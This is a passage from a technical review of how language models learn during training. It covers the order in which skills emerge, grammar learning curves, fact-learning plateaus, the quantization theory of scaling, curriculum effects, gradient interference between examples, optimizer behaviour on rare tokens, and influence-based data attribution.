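In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. The tendency is clear, but the strict form of the hypothesis, which allows no exceptions, is false for these tests. The three strongest exceptions all involve giving a first letter. The test itself may be responsible, because the simple version asks for the first letter of a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, which may be easier.

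Some of the 54 successes may also be ties, because a composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts as being in order. The checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so the test would miss a composite that the model learned slightly before its parts.

### How much the order depends on the threshold and the tasks

The agreement between models depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues define emergence. They repeated the analysis on nine of the models with four other definitions.

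| A task emerges when accuracy first reaches | Pairs of models | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best on the task | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best on the task | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

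Liu and colleagues think the relative thresholds are at fault. If the threshold is half a model's best score, a model whose best accuracy is 10% passes it at 5%, which is little evidence that it can do the task. The age of acquisition of a single token has the same weakness.

But fixed thresholds mix timing with difficulty. Suppose a model starts to improve on two tasks at the same time, but quickly reaches 95% on one and slowly reaches 70% on the other. Only the first ever passes an 80% threshold. Liu and colleagues place all the tasks that never pass the threshold together at the end of the ranking, so the rankings of two models match on any hard tasks that both fail. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore good evidence that the same tasks are easy, hard or impossible for different models, but weaker evidence that the models start learning them in the same order. For the 1.4-billion-parameter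 Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the correlation is 0.72 with the 50% threshold, but 0.09 when the threshold is half of each model's own best score.

The tasks range from copying a string to three-step arithmetic, and this wide spread of difficulty makes a high rank correlation easier to get. A set of similar tasks might show much less agreement. Some tests are very short. Basic arithmetic has ten questions, so one lucky answer raises accuracy by ten percentage points and could move the task's emergence to an earlier checkpoint.

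### Predicting a learning curve from the model's activations

Liu and colleagues also asked whether tasks that a model handles in similar ways have similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations at the end of prompts it answered correctly, and called this average a function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors.

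Across 26 composite tasks, each model's average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84. R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how closely their shapes match, regardless of height. For example, a prediction that rises from 0 to 40% could score 1 on a task where accuracy rose from 0 to 80%. The average error in accuracy, which does account for height, was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

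The difference between the two measures mattered when Liu and colleagues predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone. For the 13-billion-parameter model, R² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error also rose, from 10 to 24 points. Averaged across all models, the error grew by 13.5 points. Good predictions of a composite task's accuracy therefore depend on having other composite tasks to compare it with, and some of those are closely related. For example, the suite includes French-to-English translation in upper case and the same translation in lower case.

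The method needs full learning curves for the other tasks, and correct answers from which to build the function vector. It can reconstruct the history of a skill a model already has, but can't forecast a skill that has yet to appear.

### Grammar and the shapes of its learning curves

Tests of grammar usually rely on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in as little as possible:

- The keys to the cabinet are rusty.
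- The keys to the cabinet is rusty.

A model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. The two sentences share almost all their words, so topic and vocabulary barely affect the comparison. Guessing gives 50%. A score well below 50% means the model consistently gives the wrong sentence a higher probability, perhaps because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are".

In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) used BLiMP, a public collection of 67 sets of such pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. They tracked the score on each set through one pass over the training data, at 19 checkpoints, more than half of them in the first tenth of training. They trained four very small models themselves, with 3 to 11 million parameters, on 10 or 100 million tokens of text. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

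| Shape of the curve | Small Llama-type models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid early rise, then level | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Flat at first, then a rapid rise (S-shaped) | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Dip followed by recovery (U-shaped) | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| No real change | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Lasting decline or constant fluctuation | 27.2% | 22.4% |

U-shaped curves also occur in children, who may say "went" at first, switch to "goed" when they learn the regular past tense, and later return to "went". In the language models, lasting declines were more common than recoveries. Larger models had more regular curves. Among the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, over half the curves rose early and levelled off, and none was S-shaped, but 15 to 20% declined or never settled.

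Overall accuracy in the Pythia family rose with model size from 65% to 82%, but averages hide much of the unevenness in learning. Within a single phenomenon, such as subject–verb agreement, accuracy on one set of pairs could improve while accuracy on another got worse. In the smaller models, the two curves were sometimes almost mirror images.

The percentages are approximate because Bunzeck and Zarrieß judged the shapes by eye, with the help of fitted curves. They also counted a roughly flat curve as well behaved, whether it stayed near 90% or near 50%. The declines are unlikely to be accidents of single runs. Bunzeck and Zarrieß cite Choshen and colleagues (2022), who found that scores on some tests of syntax and word forms fell during training in two kinds of network, and from different random starts.

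### Whether rare grammar has to be learned badly

Some sets of pairs remain difficult even for the largest model that Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested. A shortage of examples in the training text may not fully explain this, because a model can learn a rare construction without many examples if it can generalize from more common ones.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) tests this with phrases such as "a lovely five days", in which a singular article precedes a plural noun. Models trained on edited collections of text learned this construction better than scrambled versions of it. The results suggest that they generalised from related phrases such as "a few days". The models also learned the construction better when its examples were more varied. The number of exact examples therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will learn a construction.

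Such borrowing may not extend to meaning. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues tested models trained on about as much text as a person encounters, using sentences such as "He can't boil an egg, let alone cook a meal". The models generalised to the form of the construction but not to its meaning. Minimal pairs that test only form would therefore overstate what the models had learned.

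Both results weaken the general argument that a persistent failure must be due to scarce data, but they don't explain the particular failures in the Pythia models, because the constructions are different. Testing the argument directly would require retraining a model with more examples of a construction it fails on, keeping everything else the same.

### Verb classes before single verbs

If models can apply what they learn from one construction to another, they may learn general patterns before they learn how individual words are used. Linguists have debated the same question about children. Some think children start by storing particular phrases and gradually generalise from them, while others think they form abstract categories early and learn the details of each word later.

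Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small, with 450 checkpoints over 400,000 steps. They used sentences that break off just before a noun, such as "She gave the book to the" or "She walked to the". Verbs of giving lead to a recipient and verbs of motion lead to a place, although both take "to". For every verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences. They then compared verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions A and B with average M, this is

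JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M),

which is zero when the predictions for the two verbs are identical.

The classes of giving and motion verbs began to separate 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from one another. In a second comparison, between verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", the classes began to separate at the same time as the verbs within them. The gap between the classes peaked by step 3,000, while verbs of the same class kept diverging until the end of training. Jian and Manning confirmed the pattern in three runs.

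The study also included a simple model that only stores examples. It counts which words occur near each verb in the training text and updates its estimates as it processes more text. In this model, verbs of giving first became less similar, because each had appeared with different words, and later became more similar. GPT-2's curves did not follow this pattern, which is good evidence that GPT-2 was not simply accumulating a separate record for each verb.

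The 50-step lead is less certain. Jian and Manning detect differences between classes with a statistical test that can pick up a tiny but consistent gap, whereas they detect differences within a class from a rise in the average divergence. The test may show a difference earlier only because it is more sensitive. Real sentences about giving and about travel also differ in their other words, so part of the early difference between classes may come from the topic of the sentence rather than the verb.

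### Facts and the plateau before them

A model can apply grammar it learned from one word to another, but it cannot work out where a particular person was born from what it has learned about other people. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied such facts in *How do language models learn facts?*, using invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A biography gives the six facts in random order, in sentences built from 25 templates for each attribute. For each person, the model is trained on 20 of these templates and tested on the other five, so it cannot succeed by reciting a sentence from training.

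The researchers could calculate how well a model would do if it had learned nothing about individuals. Employers come from a list of 500 companies, so a model that has learned the list but not who works where has an average surprisal of log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, on the employer's name. If its surprisal is lower than that for the people in its training data, it must have learned something about them.

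The main model, which had eight layers and 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. It quickly learned which values each attribute can take, which lowered its loss on the attributes to the no-knowledge level. The loss then stayed there, with accuracy near zero, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After this plateau, the model gradually learned the individual facts. The same phases appeared at other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a network that used recurrence instead of attention.

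The plateau looks like a period in which nothing happens, but the network's attention is changing. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an attention pattern sets how much each earlier token counts. Other researchers had already traced how trained models recall a fact about a person:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token.
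2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, look up what the weights store about that name.
3. A late attention layer carries the requested attribute to the place where the answer begins.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model is building the third step during the plateau. Until that step exists, when the model gets the employer's name wrong, the correction spreads over irrelevant words and very little of it reaches the layers that should store the fact.

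To test this, they trained a reference model and saved it at several points. They trained a new model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those from one of the saved versions. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model attends to the words that show which attribute comes next and gives little attention to the name, which helps it predict a plausible company but makes it harder to learn the right one.

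This experiment shows that poor attention patterns cause the delay. The evidence for the link in step 3 is indirect. The model's attention to names increases during the plateau, as one would expect if the link were forming.

### Uneven exposure and the learning of new facts

In the experiments so far, every person appeared equally often. Zucchet and colleagues then made some people more common than others by giving the person at rank i a probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 0, everyone is equally common. At 0.7, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth.

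Unequal exposure shortened the plateau, most of all when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. The model can build its recall mechanism from a few people who appear often and then use it for everyone else. Later, though, it learns facts about the least common people slowly, because they rarely appear in the training data. More extreme inequality lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to a handful of people.

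Training the model first on a small group of people and then equally on the whole population avoided much of this trade-off. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, this model ended up knowing more than models trained on any of the fixed distributions they tested. The gain was greatest when the population was large and training time was limited.

Zucchet and colleagues also tried to teach a trained model about new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. There was no such drop when they continued training on a subset of the original people.

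Part of the explanation is that the model started giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar names as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training data. Confident errors produce large weight updates, so training on new people changes the weights more than training on familiar ones does. The damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same behaviour on a simpler memory task.

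These models are small, and the facts they learn are unconnected, unlike most real facts. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that similar plateaus exist for particular abilities in models trained on natural text.

### Whether skills come in discrete units

The plateau followed by a rise suggests that training might consist of many separate acquisitions. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory in which a network's knowledge consists of discrete chunks, called quanta, that it has either learned or not. In this theory, the network first learns the quanta that the most predictions depend on, and how often each quantum is needed follows a power law.

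These assumptions are enough to produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α) depends on the quantum at rank k. Let the loss on a token be b before the model learns its quantum and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta,

average loss = a + (b − a) × (fraction of tokens that need a quantum beyond n).

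That fraction and the part of the loss above a both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n^α. Learning ten times as many quanta removes 90% of this excess loss if α is 1, but only about 20% if α is 0.1. Each quantum is learned in a jump, but there are so many quanta, and most affect so few tokens, that the average loss declines smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted relationship on artificial datasets. For language models, they grouped predictions that seem to rely on the same skill, using the gradients on individual tokens. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law that matched the measured decline in loss. They describe this result as tentative.

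Later work has given the theory some support. The short transitions in many tokens' loss curves fit it, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites similar breakthroughs in the losses of groups of examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training that repeats a limited body of text. Repetition does not add rare skills that the text lacks, so a model's size and the amount of unique text both limit how many quanta the model can learn. The paper uses this to derive a formula for the loss in which a larger model helps less when unique text is scarce.

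A good fit to the loss curve is only weak evidence that quanta exist, though, because other theories also predict power laws. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from the time a network spends stuck behind barriers of different heights, without assuming that skill frequencies follow one.

The theory also seems to be wrong about training time. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn any quantum, the time it needs to learn the quantum at rank k is proportional to k^(1+α). The excess loss then falls with the number of training steps S as 1/S^(α/(1+α)). If the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, the loss falls faster with model size, as 1/N^α. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect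 of training time. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and the two exponents are equal. This seems closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that it fully describes them.

Liu and colleagues object that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the groups they find often don't correspond to any skill a person would recognise. The theory also usually treats quanta as independent, although many skills build on others. Liu and colleagues cite their ordering of composite tasks as evidence of this dependence. But a composite operation is also likely to be rarer in ordinary text than either of its parts, so a theory based only on frequency would predict the same order. Comparing composites with equally rare simple tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

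A model can learn a skill gradually even when its accuracy jumps suddenly. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually developed useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. The recall mechanism in Zucchet and colleagues' models also formed gradually before it had any visible effect on accuracy, which then rose fairly abruptly.

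### Whether a different order of data changes the phases

If skills depend on one another, rearranging the training text might change the order in which a model learns them. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested the effect of text order on Pythia models. Every run used the same passages of 2,048 tokens, arranged in one of four orders. One order was random. The others sorted the passages from low to high by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in all four orders, and a model with 1 billion parameters in two of them.

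To identify phases, the researchers took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states and estimates how the states follow one another. With five states, training went through the same sequence under all four orderings. The model spent longer in one of the earlier phases when the data was sorted by word frequency, and longer in a later one when it was sorted by age of acquisition or verb variety.

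Elgaar and Amiri conclude that these orderings change how long a model spends in each phase and which data it trains on during that phase, but don't create new phases. The evidence for this is narrow, because they fitted the phase model only to the runs with 14 million parameters. The phase model's states also describe a language model's weights, not what it can do. Two language models could therefore pass through the same five states even if one learned a grammatical rule early and the other never learned it.

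Their grammar tests suggest that something like this can happen. Averaged over the models with up to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety raised final accuracy by about 9 points on one type of question, although the largest of these models did not benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases with superlative quantifiers such as "at least". Most other tests showed little difference.

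When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the order for verb variety in one small model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. In the smallest models, random order also led to noisier gradients and a rise in loss late in training, which the sorted orders largely avoided. These differences were smaller in larger models.

Sorting passages by word frequency also sorts them by source, with more computer code early and more general web pages late. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the difficulty of the language or the change of subject caused the effects.

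Changing what the data contains can have a stronger effect than changing its order. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities. In controlled experiments, the composition of the training data determined which phases appeared and when. The same phases occur in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. These results are compatible with those of Elgaar and Amiri, who never changed which passages the models saw and who defined phases by the state of the weights instead of performance on one task. But they mean that a shared sequence of phases may partly reflect how similar most training collections are.

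## How training on one example changes predictions on others

Because a model uses the same weights for every prediction, an update that lowers the loss on one example can lower, raise or barely change the loss on another. If the update is small, the gradients of the two losses are enough to tell which will happen.

### The gradient dot product

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on example j. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, the loss on j changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the change:

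change in loss on j ≈ gⱼ · Δw.

Plain gradient descent on example i alone moves the weights by −η gᵢ, where η is the learning rate. Substituting this for Δw gives

change in loss on j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ).

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient on example i is (2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. How training on i affects another example depends on the direction of that example's gradient.

| Gradient on the other example | Direction compared with (2, 1) | Dot product | Change in that example's loss |
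|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), example i itself | Identical | 5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Broadly aligned | 3 | −0.3 |
| (−1, 2) | Orthogonal (at right angles) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | Opposed | −2 | +0.2 |

The rule is symmetric, so training on the opposed example alone would raise the loss on i by the same 0.2. If both examples are in one batch, their average gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The step then lowers the loss on i by 0.15, raises the loss on the opposed example by 0.05, and lowers the mean loss by 0.05.

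The last layer of a language model shows where opposition can come from. This layer turns a list of activations x, which represents the context, into a score for each token. Let e be the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that occurred. Within this layer,

gᵢ · gⱼ = (xᵢ · xⱼ) × (eᵢ · eⱼ).

Suppose a model represents two contexts identically and gives "the" and a line break a probability of 0.5 each. If "the" follows the first context and a line break follows the second, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their dot product is −0.5, so training on either example makes the model's prediction on the other worse. If the model learned orthogonal activations for the two contexts, this interference would disappear in the output layer.

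The rule ignores curvature, so it can fail when an update is large. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested its accuracy in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* by moving models along their next weight update and recording the loss on individual tokens. Near the actual step, most of the losses changed almost linearly. After the first few thousand training steps, the correlation between the actual and linearly estimated changes was close to 1. The models used AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales gradients, so the result supports the general formula gⱼ · Δw, not the special case for plain gradient descent.

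### Cancellation and the early slowdown in loss

Mircea and colleagues trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens each. In every model, the loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly between steps 4,600 and 6,000. Doubling the number of steps lowered the smallest model's loss by about 11% before the slowdown and by less than 1% after it.

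Progress can slow because the losses on individual tokens change less, or because rises and falls increasingly cancel. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues compared each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. Cancellation is

D = 1 − |sum of changes| ÷ sum of |changes|.

D is 0 when every loss moves in the same direction and 1 when the rises exactly balance the falls. For the four-token example given earlier, it is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If M is the average size of a change regardless of direction, then

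size of the change in mean loss = M × (1 − D).

During the slowdown, M fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have reduced progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut the factor 1 − D tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05. Together, the two changes reduced progress about fifteenfold. When D is 0.95, the losses that rise cancel about 90% of the improvement from those that fall.

Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and propose it as the mechanism behind the slowdown. They acknowledge that cancellation and slowdown occurring together isn't enough to show that one causes the other, so they also broke down the first-order change in loss. They found that opposed gradients on individual tokens account for most of the cancellation.

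The measurements still don't establish the causal claim. The formula with M and D holds for any set of changes, so it shows how the progress disappeared but not why. Gradients also cancel wherever the average loss reaches a minimum. If "the" and a line break are equally likely after a context, a model that predicts 0.5 for each has opposed gradients on the two outcomes even though it has nothing left to learn. Growing cancellation could therefore result from learning the easy regularities rather than hinder learning the rest. A stronger test would reduce the opposition between gradients directly and check whether the slowdown weakens.

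D also depends on the time between measurements. Over longer intervals, short-lived rises and falls in loss average out and D is lower. When Mircea and colleagues measured changes after a single step, D on held-out tokens approached 1 well before the slowdown. They note that their gradient analysis covers single steps, while the changes in loss build up over many.

The mean loss keeps falling after the slowdown, although the name "zero-sum" can suggest that training achieves little by then. Mircea and colleagues also compared two public OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints with equal loss. The smaller model, which was past its slowdown, usually did better on several standard tests than the larger one, which wasn't. Some useful learning may therefore happen in the slow phase, although the two models also differed in size and in how long they had trained.

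### What larger models change

Larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. Among the six models, the loss at the slowdown was 4.05 in the smallest, with 14 million parameters, and 3.16 in the largest, with 472 million, though the second-largest had a slightly lower loss, 3.14. After the slowdown, each doubling of training lowered the loss by about 2.4% in the largest model and 0.9% in the smallest.

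These two advantages seem to arise separately. Most of the difference in loss at the slowdown already existed by step 32, when larger models had larger gradients. Their faster progress later is associated with less cancellation between token losses. Although gradient opposition averaged over all weights was slightly higher in larger models, Mircea and colleagues point out that these models also had more weights with low opposition, which may provide more directions in which many tokens can improve together.

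Larger models also improved more consistently on the batch they had just trained on. After the slowdown, cancellation within that batch decreased, especially in larger models. A single step brought no similar benefit on held-out text, where gains appeared only over many steps.

The loss curves of the two OLMo models bend in the same way. Their early checkpoints were saved too far apart to measure cancellation, so the direct evidence for it comes only from models with up to 472 million parameters.

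### Groups of examples with opposing signals

Earlier work had found strong opposition between small groups of examples. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained image classifiers and found that the training images whose loss rose or fell most after each step often formed pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels. In one pair, the first group showed planes against a blue sky and the second showed other things against a blue sky. When the classifier relies more on the rule "sky means plane", its loss falls on the first group and rises on the second.

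With plain gradient descent, the losses on the two groups can swing back and forth. Let u be how far the network's reliance on the rule is from the value that balances the groups, and let h be the curvature of the loss in that direction. A simple quadratic loss of ½hu² has a slope of hu, so one step multiplies u by 1 − ηh. At a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

- with h = 5, the factor is 0.5 and u shrinks steadily;
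- with h = 15, the factor is −0.5, so u changes sign at each step but still shrinks;
- with h = 21, the factor is −1.1, so u changes sign and grows.

As the network amplifies its useful features, it also becomes more sensitive to the colour of the sky, and h rises. The losses on the two groups then swing in opposite directions, by a growing amount. Few images belong to either group, so the average loss barely changes until the swings are large enough to cause a spike.

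Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by passing a plain sky-coloured image through a network during training. The prediction swung between "plane" and other classes, while the network's response to the colour grew and then slowly declined. In another network, trained with a very small learning rate, the prediction did not swing and the responses to such features kept growing. Instability may therefore help a network stop relying on a crude cue.

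The swings are extreme only for outliers, but loss rose on about half of all training images at each step. In text, one opposing pair is a colon followed by "the" and a colon followed by a line break. The evidence from text is thinner than that from images. Rosenfeld and Risteski also separated the groups by eye, without formally defining a feature or an outlier. They leave open whether reducing the influence of these groups is necessary for better training or merely accompanies it.

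The later language-model experiments support the claim that examples oppose each other, but not the claim that overshooting causes the cancellation. Mircea and colleagues found that curvature along the direction of each update peaked before the slowdown and then fell. If overshooting were the cause, curvature should have stayed high. The two studies used different optimizers and measured curvature in different directions, so the newer result doesn't refute the account of image classifiers.

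### Rare tokens and the choice of optimizer

In the gradient of the average loss, each token's influence is proportional to how often it occurs. A few tokens are extremely common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of any text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent on random batches made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, made progress on every group.

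They explain the difference with a simplified model in which each kind of token has its own weight wₖ and a loss of ½wₖ². If the token has frequency πₖ, the average loss includes πₖ times that amount, so after t steps of plain gradient descent

wₖ = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ × starting value.

With a learning rate of 1, the weight of a common token with a frequency of 0.5 shrinks to a thousandth of its starting value in 10 steps, while the weight of a rare token with a frequency of 0.001 takes about 6,900 steps. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because above 4 the common token's weight would overshoot by more at every step.

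Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size, which in this model removes most of the effect of the class frequency πₖ. Sign descent, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, removes it completely. Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple classifier trained in very small steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on a class eventually falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

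Several experiments support frequency as a cause. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 artificial classes, with five images each, to a set of handwritten digits on which both optimizers work well. Plain gradient descent then made almost no progress on the half of the images that belonged to rare classes. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so the problem isn't that random batches miss rare examples. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped plain gradient descent.

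Unequal frequencies don't fully explain Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent, and Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that they do. They describe datasets with very unequal frequencies on which gradient descent learns every class quickly, because the examples are nearly orthogonal and the network learns each one independently. The simplified model also leaves out interference, because each token has its own weight. In a real network, common and rare tokens share weights, and Adam rescales the combined gradient for each weight rather than each token's contribution to it. Common tasks can therefore still interfere with learning rare ones.

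Adam's rescaling of the gradient can change which examples benefit from an update. Suppose the gradient on example i is (2, 1) and the gradient on example j is (−1, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain gradient step on i moves the weights by (−0.2, −0.1) and raises the loss on j by about 0.05. A step of sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves them by (−0.1, −0.1) and lowers the loss on j by about 0.05. The dot product of the two gradients is therefore not enough to predict whether an Adam step on one example will raise or lower the loss on the other.

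Mircea and colleagues later compared newer optimizers with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, using a model with 144 million parameters. AdEMAMix, which also uses older gradients, usually led to less cancellation after the slowdown and slightly faster progress. With Muon, the slowdown came at about step 1,600 instead of 5,700, and training later became unstable. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, which may have contributed to the instability, and they describe these comparisons as preliminary.

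### Influence that changes during training

The gradient rule describes a single update. Influence functions estimate something broader, which is how the loss on one example would respond if another example had slightly more weight in the training loss. In the classical version, which comes from statistics,

influence of i on j = −gⱼ · H⁻¹gᵢ,

where both gradients come from the final weights and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss there. This resembles the gradient rule, with the inverse of the curvature in place of the learning rate. A negative value means that more weight on i would lower the loss on j.

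Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used a different formula that they could apply at any checkpoint:

influence of i on j = −covariance(loss on i, loss on j).

To estimate the covariance, they started from a checkpoint and took many small, noisy training steps while pulling the weights back towards the starting point. They recorded both losses along the way. If the loss on "dog" is 1, 2 and 3 at three nearby settings of the weights and the loss on "sparrow" is 2, 3 and 4, the losses rise together. The covariance is then positive and the influence is negative, so training on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow". If the losses on "sparrow" are 4, 3 and 2 instead, training on "dog" raises the loss on "sparrow".

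When the nearby weights vary equally in all directions, the covariance is approximately proportional to gᵢ · gⱼ, so its sign agrees with the gradient rule.

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that learns the features of eight animals and plants. The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps, which makes its training simple enough to analyse mathematically. It learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species such as dogs and cats. Training on "dog" improved the network's predictions for "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made them worse once it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

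A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the remaining error on "dog" is 2 units in the direction that separates animals from plants and 1 unit in the direction that separates mammals from birds. For "sparrow", the errors are 2 and −1. As long as the network represents the two animals similarly, their gradients in the second layer have a dot product proportional to 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, so training on either one reduces the error on the other. Once the network has mostly learned what animals have in common, the first error might fall to 0.2 for both, while the second errors stay the same. The sum becomes 0.04 − 1 = −0.96, so training on "dog" now increases the error on "sparrow".

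Lee and colleagues checked the pattern by retraining the network without "dog" and comparing its losses on the other examples with those from the original run at every point in training. The differences closely followed the estimated influence. Some of this agreement arises because the main comparison uses the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. But a separate mathematical derivation and the classical formula, adjusted to make H invertible, both gave the same changes of sign.

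They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes over the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt the learning of "cat" most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier. Training on the same example can therefore help or hurt the learning of another, depending on when it happens.

### Influence between tokens in language models

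Lee and colleagues measured influence between classes of tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia language model, using correlations instead of covariances for stability. Very early in training, training on opening brackets and similar delimiters improved predictions of closing ones, and vice versa. The effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

Another class consisted of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model can predict "B" by copying what followed the first "A". This is called induction, and the attention components that do it are called induction heads. Influence between these tokens strengthened from about step 128 to about step 30,000, then weakened.

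The public checkpoints are too sparse to show exactly when the change happens, so Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first, so that only induction could help the model predict the second half. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences increased sharply at about the time induction heads formed, while influence involving the unrepeated parts stayed low.

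In these measurements, influence and ability change together. To test whether timing has a causal effect, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each run, they quadrupled the loss on induction tokens for 500 steps, starting at a different point in training.

| Start of the extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
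|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming |
| Step 2,000 | Little effect on when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

More practice at the wrong time could therefore hold back the ability it was meant to improve. The influence measured in the unmodified run roughly predicted when more practice would help. All the runs shared one random start, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing varies between starts. The same periods may not exist in a model thousands of times larger.

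### What attribution at the final checkpoint can miss

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Many methods compute their scores only from the final weights. The argument that these scores can mislead has five steps:

1. Someone wants to know which training examples taught the model to make a certain prediction.
2. A score from the final checkpoint estimates how the loss on that prediction would respond to a small change in an example's weight, using the gradients and curvature at the end of training.
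3. The classical formula assumes that training has reached a single stable minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. In a neural network, some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, so H has no inverse, and researchers have to add a damping term.
4. The influence of one example on another can change in size and sign during training.
5. The final score therefore doesn't determine what the example contributed earlier.

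Suppose an example lowers the loss on a prediction by 5 units early in training, lowers it by 1 in the middle and raises it by 2 near the end. In total, the example lowers the loss by 4 units. A score based only on the last stage would make the example look harmful, even though it improved the prediction overall.

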